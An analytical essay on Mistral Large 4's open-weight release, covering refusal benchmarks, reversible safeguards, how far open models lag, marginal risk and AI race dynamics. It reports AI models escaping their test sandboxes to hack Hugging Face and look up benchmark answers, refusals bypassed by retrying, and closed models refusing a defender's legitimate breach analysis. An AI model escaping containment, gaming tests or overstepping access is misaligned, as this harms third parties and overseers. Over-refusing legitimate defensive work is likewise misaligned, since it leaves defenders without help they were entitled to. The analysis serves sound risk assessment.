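Mistral ran this test itself, using the cyber-related prompts from JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Researchers published all three in 2024 to check whether models comply with harmful requests. AgentHarm's requests are for tasks that take several steps and the use of tools. Only part of each collection concerns computers, so the gap between Large 4 and Kimi K3 may reflect only a few prompts. The gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is too big for a few prompts to explain, and it is good evidence that Mistral put real effort into refusals and that some of its rivals put in less.

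The figure is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could get. The model failed to refuse about one in thirty of these prompts, and an attacker can reword a request and try again. The benchmark's creators had also already labelled these prompts as harmful, but a real attacker need not mention any crime. "Find the flaw in this program and prove that it is real" is also what a defender would ask, and Mistral advertises that Large 4 will do it "without unnecessary refusals". The model's only evidence of who owns the program is the wording of the request, which the attacker chooses.

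Maier reports that Mistral has already observed some cyber misuse in live traffic and is adjusting its guardrails. Mistral can notice such misuse, block the account and change the model on its own servers, but not when a copy runs on somebody else's machine. Maier also points out that people who hold the weights can remove refusals by further training, and that none of the refusal figures measures this. Mistral did not publish the reduced-moderation version it gave to vetted partners, but a user who retrains the public one could end up with something similar.

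The 96.6% figure therefore applies to the model as Mistral shipped it, when users openly ask for help with crime. That is worth having because it covers a fair number of careless or unskilled users, but it does not cover a skilled group with its own copy of the model.

### Who else has checked?

Artificial Analysis tested what the model can do, not whether its safeguards hold. The red-teamers were better placed to test the safeguards, but Mistral chose them, and Stanciuc notes that the company describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. The security partners' public comments mostly praised the model's usefulness. LeMagIT reports that Orange Cyberdefense, a large European security company, also plans to test Large 4 in depth. LeMagIT itself concludes that releasing the weights taught people little about the model's strengths and flaws.

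There is also a gap in the evidence about biological weapons. The refusal figure covers only cyber requests, and neither the Cyber Index nor the Intelligence Index tests whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. The low science score is slightly reassuring, but it is poor evidence about virology because it comes from two tests, one of scientific work in a computer terminal and one of research-level physics. Maier, who drew on the model card and both of Mistral's announcements, describes no biological test and no independent evaluation of other severe risks. Mistral may have done such tests, but if it did, the results should have been easy to find before the weights came out, because publishing the weights is the one step a developer can't reverse.

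### Mistral's case for publishing

Mistral argues that refusals by closed models can leave defenders with worse tools than attackers. A security team often has to prove that a flaw exists in order to repair it, and closed models may refuse to help because this work looks a lot like the first half of an attack. Attackers, meanwhile, are finding ways around the same refusals.

An incident in July 2026 supports this. During a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but Nolan reports that the models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

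Mistral's other argument for open weights is continuity of access. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry that somebody could cut off their access to closed models. Once weights are public, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access". A month before the Hugging Face incident, a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. A hospital that relied on one of them to monitor its network would have had to find a substitute quickly.

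These are good arguments for letting defenders hold a capable model that does what they ask, but less convincing ones for giving it to everyone. Mistral could give the weights to vetted customers under contract, and they would still get the permissive behaviour and guaranteed access. It did something close to this in October, when it gave vetted partners a less restricted version. The best reply is that vetting tends to favour big organisations, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program also needs to find its flaws. The strength of this reply depends on how many such volunteers can get four B200 chips or pay someone who has them.

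The Hugging Face team had an open model to switch to months before Large 4 existed. If Chinese open models are already good enough for this work, Large 4 adds less danger than its scores suggest, but also less benefit for defenders. Stock argues that companies should not rely on Chinese models, because the models may face export controls and because someone could alter one to leak a company's secrets. The risk of leaks is serious for a bank. The concern about export controls is hard to reconcile with his own view that nobody can cut off access to public weights, although such controls could still keep customers from getting later versions.

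### Did rejecting AGI make a difference?

Mistral built a broad model with strong security skills and published it, despite Mensch's doubts about AGI. It had ordinary commercial reasons to do both, since its customers wanted software that finds flaws and wanted to run it on their own machines.

Mistral says that Large 4's security abilities "extend beyond what it was explicitly trained for", and gives malware analysis as an example. Anthropic said much the same about Mythos, but Mistral, unlike Anthropic, was openly trying to make a model that was good at security. Large 4 is therefore mainly an example of a company deliberately pursuing a dual-use skill, and only partly an example of an unplanned skill.

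Mistral's attitude to AGI is not a good explanation for the release, however. DeepSeek says it is aiming for AGI, and it publishes open models that score higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index. One of them, V4 Pro, also refuses far fewer malicious requests. Cohere shares Mistral's scepticism and could make different choices about what to release. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much harm a model has caused. Large 4 had been public for little more than a month by early December, and an attacker who runs a private copy has no reason to tell anyone.

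## How much does releasing a model's weights add to the danger?

Mistral cannot control the copies of Large 4 that people have downloaded since 29 October. Releasing weights makes a model more dangerous mainly because the developer loses this control. The added danger depends heavily on what models people could already download.

### What the developer gives up

A company that keeps its weights private can see how customers use the model. It can scan requests and answers for signs of abuse with separate programs called classifiers. It can also ban a user, fix a safeguard after somebody finds a way around it, or withdraw the model. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. Developers don't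 really dispute this. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A developer may want to withdraw a model because the model itself misbehaves, as well as because criminals use it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train its next model to behave better, but anyone who downloaded K3 can keep running it as it is.

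Some control remains when the released model is very large. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so many people will pay a hosting company to run it. A hosting company can monitor its customers and ban them, which is a real obstacle to misuse by anyone who can't afford to rent the chips directly.

### Do safeguards survive retraining?

Developers usually safeguard open models with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with an attack. This training leaves most of the underlying skill in place, and AISI says it is "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

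Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company retrained it to be as good as they could make it at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model was still worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI counted this in favour of release. This kind of test is much better than a refusal rate such as Mistral's 96.6%, because it measures what an attacker could end up with.

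Some models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

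A more durable approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch on data without text relevant to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1% of Large 4's total, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on a model that can infer some of the missing knowledge.

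Moonshot has since tried filtering on a very large model, with less encouraging results. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore reduced the model's successes by about a tenth, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

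I would expect roughly this result if models learn much of their hacking skill from ordinary programming. A developer can delete papers about pathogens without making a model worse at accounting, but a model trained on nothing about how programs fail wouldn't be a good coding agent. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing material back in, and the unfiltered version's 90.5% is a reasonable guess at the result. Filtering looks promising for biology, but I don't expect it to make open coding models safe.

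### How far behind are open models?

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, and the gap gives defenders time to prepare. A software company can use a closed model to find and fix its flaws before similar abilities are free to download. To measure the gap, researchers usually take an open model's score and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = date of the count − date when a closed model first reached that score

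*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts general benchmark results from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

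In October, open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used a version of Epoch's capabilities index that covers only security tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 171. These numbers are fairly rough, because some of the scores come from only a few tests and Mistral's charts ranked GLM-5.3 far below other open models.

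Some of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when people counted. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI counted to mid-October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Counting to the announcement would give four or five months. Epoch AI also published its figure before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

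Open models probably do lag more at hacking than at other things, though. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. When the British and American institutes tested the older Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target in none of 41 cases, while the closed models most capable at hacking did so in 20 on average, NIST reports. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may explain this. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that distilled Claude would pick up its general skills but miss much of its hacking ability. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained K3.

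How far open models appear to lag also depends on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident. Raschka also notes that AI labs may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept to themselves.

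The most recent security result suggests that open models are keeping pace with closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models, and it thinks that gap has broadly held.

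All of these figures may overstate how far behind an attacker is. TechInformed notes that the American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison had their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have them on, so a criminal whom Astra refuses could get more help from a lower-scoring open model that agrees to everything.

### What one more release adds

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk. They found that much of the research on misuse had not compared open models with what was already available. A model's ability to write a scam email is weak evidence of marginal risk, because people could already write scam emails.

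On Moonshot's test, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so anyone who wanted an open model for writing exploits already had a slightly better one. Going by this test alone, releasing K3.1 Pro added almost nothing to the danger. Publishing the unfiltered version, which scored 90.5%, would have raised the best available score by about 5 points.

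If DeepSeek's model had not existed and the best open model had been K3, at 33.3%, releasing K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open score by nearly 48 points. It would also have been the first open model able to exploit most of the flaws in the test. The same model would then have added a great deal of danger instead of roughly none. Moonshot seems to have reasoned similarly, since it said it made the cuts to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do.

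The harm a release adds also depends on how soon somebody else would publish a similar model. A crude estimate is (H₁ − H₀) × T, where H₁ and H₀ are the monthly harm with and without the release, and T is the number of months until the similar model would come out. If the first open model of its kind leads to ten extra serious break-ins a month, and a rival would have released an equivalent five months later, the release is responsible for about 50 break-ins. If an equivalent is already out, H₁ and H₀ are nearly equal and the added harm is close to zero.

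I think this reasoning is basically right, but developers can abuse it. Suppose the best open model solves 80% of a set of attacks, and five companies then release models in turn, each solving 2 percentage points more than the last. Each company can truthfully say it added very little, but the best open model now solves 90%. T is also easy to underestimate, because each company can say a rival was about to publish anyway, and the rival may be saying the same about it.

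A new model can also be more dangerous in ways that a benchmark score doesn't measure. Two models that each solve 80% of the tasks may solve different ones, and one may be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

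Restricting the best closed models was still giving defenders some time in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, which came out that summer, failed to gain full control in any of the ExploitBench cases. Uren (2026) was therefore too early in arguing in June, before K3 came out, that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. But the argument for restriction gets weaker with each release like K3.1 Pro.

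A model can be dangerous even if releasing its weights adds little risk. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox. The browser's code is public, so outsiders can often read a fix before users get the update that contains it. An attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw and attack users who don't have the update yet. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in this way for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Releasing another open model with the same ability would add little risk, but only because attackers can already use GLM-5.3.

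For Large 4, the marginal-risk argument mostly favours Mistral. Criminals have no obvious reason to avoid the Chinese models that match it, while banks and governments often have one, so Large 4 might help defenders more than attackers. The argument would no longer hold if Mistral caught up with the big American companies within months, as Mensch has said it will, and released the weights of the resulting model.

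### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's technical report says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

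Once inside, the agent gained higher privileges and moved through the company's internal systems. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Anthropic's models refused much of the work because the events were full of exploit code and attack commands, Fortune (2026) reports. The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the leaked credentials never left the company, ITPro notes. Hugging Face complained that its own investigators were bound by a usage policy while "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

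This was a real emergency, so it is much better evidence than a vendor's endorsement. It also counts against the view that keeping weights private keeps a model contained, since the attackers were closed models that had escaped from their developer.

One reply is that vetted access to less restricted models would meet the same need. But a company would have to sign up before it was attacked, because applying during a break-in would be impractical. Some companies would also refuse to send stolen passwords to any outside server, so they would need the weights.

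Another reply is that Hugging Face benefited from the same lack of refusals that SaferAI criticised. GLM-5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse the team's requests, but it doesn't refuse attackers either. The team also needed a model that could make sense of a large volume of logs, which may take much less skill than writing new exploits. The incident is therefore a strong reason to let defenders keep existing open models, but a weaker reason to publish every more powerful model.

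### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI said its models were responsible, two dozen companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It urged American policymakers to protect open-weight models, which the government seemed to be considering limiting. The first signatories included Mistral, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to AI News (2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

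The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet. On safety, it argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The Hugging Face breach is a good example of such a failure, although the victim detected it.

The comparison with software fails on security fixes, which matter most here. A fix to an open-source program protects everyone who installs it, but updating a model with better safeguards doesn't stop an attacker from using the old copy, which they have no reason to replace. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models as well as to people who train closed ones. That doesn't make the letter wrong, and outside researchers need weights for some kinds of safety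 research, as AISI says.

### Openness is separate from the goal

OpenAI, which aims to build AGI, and Mistral, which dismisses the idea, signed the same letter. Some companies that want to build AGI publish their models' weights and some don't, and the same is true of companies that don't want to build it.

| | Developer says it aims at AGI | Developer rejects AGI as a goal or an idea |
|---|---|---|
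| **Public weights** | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; OpenAI's gpt-oss | Mistral Large 4 |
| **Private weights** | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 | Mistral Medium 3 (2025) |

OpenAI and Mistral each appear in both rows because they made commercial and safety decisions about particular models. Neither changed its view of AGI between releases.

The open models that worry security researchers most come largely from companies in the top left. DeepSeek says it is aiming for AGI, and so does Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 wrote the Firefox exploits. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also named AGI as the goal. If every company that rejects AGI stopped publishing weights, an attacker would still have GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

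A company's beliefs about risk may influence what it publishes more than what it hopes to build does. A developer that thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown has less reason to withhold a model. But even these beliefs don't reliably predict what a company will publish. Moonshot, which wants AGI, removed hacking material from its training data before an open release, while Mistral, which doubts AGI, advertised its open model's security skills.

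## Do companies that reject the goal still speed up the race?

A developer can also add to the danger indirectly, by putting pressure on its rivals. If Mistral wins customers from OpenAI, OpenAI might respond by testing its next model for less time and releasing it sooner. Mistral would then have added to the danger even if its own models were harmless.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins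 with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose every team knows how able the others are, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by lowering its own to just under 0.2. That gives it nearly a 20% chance of success, while losing gives it nothing. The leader therefore has to choose a lower level. If it chooses 0.3, the runner-up has no reason to compete, because it would have to abandon all precautions just to draw level, and disaster would then be certain. With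 a lead of only 0.1, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.1 to deter the runner-up.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead over the runner-up | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

Only the gap between the top two teams matters here. If a team in sixth place doubled its ability but stayed outside the top two, the leader would do nothing differently. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams increases the danger, but that is because they draw abilities at random, and the top two are likely to be closer together when there are more teams. If abilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five.

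A team that is behind matters more if nobody knows who is ahead, because each team then has to worry about all the others. Public benchmarks give AI companies a rough idea of who is ahead, but they don't cover unreleased models.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model uses no data, and its teams can go faster only by being less careful, whereas a real company can also buy more chips.

### What if the follower only wants customers?

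Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above depends only on the runner-up's, because the leader is guarding against the runner-up cutting corners. A company that wants to sell software to banks, and doesn't mind who builds AGI, has an enmity close to zero. Even if such a company were only 0.1 behind, the leader could still choose to be completely safe. Rejecting the goal should therefore make a follower a less dangerous rival, provided that it is sincere and the leader believes it. This description fits Cohere fairly well but fits Mistral poorly, since Mistral says it is committed to building the world's most capable models.

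A business follower can still apply pressure that the model leaves out. The model has a single prize at the end, whereas real AI companies compete for customers all the time and spend the revenue on their next AI system. A follower can take some of that revenue without any hope of finishing first. This could slow the leader down by leaving it less money for chips, or speed it up because losing customers gives it a reason to hurry.

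### Price and refusals

The most obvious way to take customers is to charge less, and Mistral isn't especially good at it. Nolan reports that the preview of Large 4 cost over four times as much per task as comparable open models. Mistral says the model uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which helps, but American companies probably face more price pressure from Chinese developers than from Mistral.

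Price competition can make AI less safe because precautions cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skipped such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power. OpenAI announced the monitoring despite the cost, within weeks of admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

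Mistral has a stronger pitch on refusals, advertising that Large 4 helps defenders without refusing unnecessarily. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the safeguards on its Fable model "overly broad". A company that hears this complaint from customers while a competitor advertises fewer refusals has a reason to loosen its safeguards.

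Loosening some refusals would be fine, since stopping a hospital from checking its own network protects nobody. *Europe's AI wake-up call* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted security firms and operators of critical infrastructure early access to their strongest cyber models, which lets them serve such customers without relaxing the rules for everyone. The companies say they do this to give defenders a head start, so it is not evidence that they were responding to Mistral. But competition over refusals would do some good if it led to more vetted access.

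### Published methods and weights

A follower that publishes its weights also gives other developers something to build on. A startup that cannot afford to train a trillion-parameter model can start from Large 4 and spend its money on further training. This probably speeds up other followers more than it does the leaders, who have little to learn from a weaker model. Followers can also learn from closed models if they are willing to break the rules. Nolan reports that in June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges.

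Published methods could matter more to the leaders. Because its cluster is so small, Mistral has a strong incentive to find techniques that save computing power. A leader could apply a published technique to a far bigger cluster, so a company well behind the frontier could speed up the companies at the front. But this would happen only if the leaders' own researchers had missed the technique. Large 4's late improvement came from extra reinforcement learning, which every leading developer already uses.

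### The June 2026 suspension

The US government gave Mistral's pitch its biggest boost. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including American ones.

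The government's letter didn't explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws. It said all of them were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small.

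The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

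By then, European confidence had already been damaged. France's advisory council on AI and digital technology raised the alarm within days, and *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (Clubic, 2026) describes the council's fear of another "kill switch". On 17 June, *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mensch had used the sudden attention to announce a new open-weight model for the summer.

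Mensch had already made this argument in May, when he told the French National Assembly that Europe had roughly two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". He later told Nolan that the suspension was "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about".

If Anthropic understood the order correctly, the order was meant to stop people from misusing a model that is good at hacking. But it also gave foreign customers a strong reason to prefer models that no government can switch off, and anyone can remove those models' safeguards. Governments that restrict closed models should expect this side effect.

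It is harder to tell how much business the suspension brought Mistral. Investors valued the company at €21 billion in September, but they were also betting on its products and on Europe's wish for independence, which was already strong before June.

### Governments that want their own supplier

National demand can keep a trailing company in the race after ordinary customers would have left. In an October essay, "Build or surrender", Mensch called leaving frontier models to the US and China "a fundamental mistake". By his figures, Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Constantin reports that Mistral wants more money from investors and six times as much computing capacity within a year.

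Cohere makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Nolan that independence has to start with chips, power and data centres under national control. He said countries that can't manage this should form alliances to counter American and Chinese dominance of the infrastructure.

This demand could undo the benefit of having a follower that doesn't care about winning. A bank doesn't much mind who has the best model if it can buy access, but a government may mind a great deal, especially if it agrees with Mensch that relying on foreign AI in the armed forces would be "irreparable". If that government pays for a company's chips, the company could end up racing on behalf of a customer with high enmity, whatever its chief executive thinks of AGI.

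Not all European leaders want to pay for this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argues that the gains lie in using frontier AI, which doesn't require Europe to train it. A government that fears a kill switch could also run an existing open model in its own data centre. Mistral can't offer complete independence, because it still relies partly on American chips and cloud computing. National demand will probably fund some frontier training that wouldn't otherwise happen, but how much is unclear.

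### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for testing models and responding to dangerous results, also refer to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new route. If another frontier developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

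OpenAI can do this only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

The promise to stay more protective is easy to keep if the other developer has published its model's weights. People can remove an open model's refusals, so almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but a dangerous open model makes it easier to meet, because OpenAI could argue that criminals would use the open model instead. OpenAI also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and none of the special conditions apply to that judgement.

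Anthropic has gone further in tying its promises to what its rivals do. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

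The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies its promises to delay only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

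If competitors are close, Anthropic promises to match their precautions, and to delay until it can. Both promises apply only when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a good case for safety, so one careless rival at that level is enough to release it from them. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to doing so.

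Google DeepMind and Meta have included similar caveats in their safety frameworks. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, based its danger thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that test, Meta could count its own model as less dangerous if a rival had already released a similar one.

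Outside reviewers for the AI Safety Index scorecard concluded in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

### Could Mistral trigger these clauses?

Mistral is far from affecting Anthropic's promises to delay. To do so, it would need to have, or be about to build, a model that could replace a leading lab's researchers, and nothing in Large 4's results suggests either. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

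OpenAI's clause is easier to trigger, because the rival has to reach a certain level of danger but doesn't have to be close to the lead. Large 4 would probably fail the test of comparable safeguards, since anyone can download and retrain it. It is less clear whether its hacking skills count as High, because Mistral's published tests don't show whether it can write exploits for well-defended software. OpenAI would also have to regard Mistral as a frontier developer.

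Even if Large 4 qualified, it would make little difference, because OpenAI would already have better excuses to relax its safeguards if it wanted one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on simulated attacks, and GLM-5.3 has written working exploits for Firefox.

The clause could matter more at the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one could match Astra in spring 2027. A Chinese company will probably release the first open model to do so, but Mistral would have a chance if its sixfold expansion goes well. OpenAI would then have to decide whether Astra's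 safeguards were still worth keeping.

These terms may change before then. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

### Why the effect is probably small

Mistral and Cohere are small competitors. Mistral's models trail the best American ones, its cluster is far smaller, and even its 2026 revenue target of €1 billion is a fraction of what the American leaders earn.

The leading AI companies mostly worry about each other. In June, Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro by about a month to adjust it and gather feedback from testers, while Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling ahead of Google in coding. Nolan reports that prominent Google researchers were also leaving for those two companies. Mistral and Cohere play no part in either account.

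The evidence that competition causes companies to weaken their safeguards comes largely from the companies themselves. Kaplan's remark and Anthropic's policy are both fairly direct evidence. In the policy, the company explains that it changed course because the overall risk depends on several developers. But both refer to competitors in general, without naming Mistral or Cohere. Companies also have a motive to blame their rivals for decisions they wanted to make anyway. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite describes pushing for the change for about a year, and notes that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

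There is also some evidence that a leading developer can slow down alone. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI later said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI was evidently able to accept that disadvantage, at least for a while and after an embarrassing breach.

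The June suspension could provide better evidence, because it took two leading models off the market for reasons unrelated to Mistral. If many customers moved to Mistral and stayed, and Anthropic then loosened its safeguards to win them back, that would be a good reason to think that followers influence leaders. Testing this would take data on what customers spent before and after the suspension. So far, the clearest change in Anthropic's behaviour is the security commitments it made to the government, which point towards more caution.

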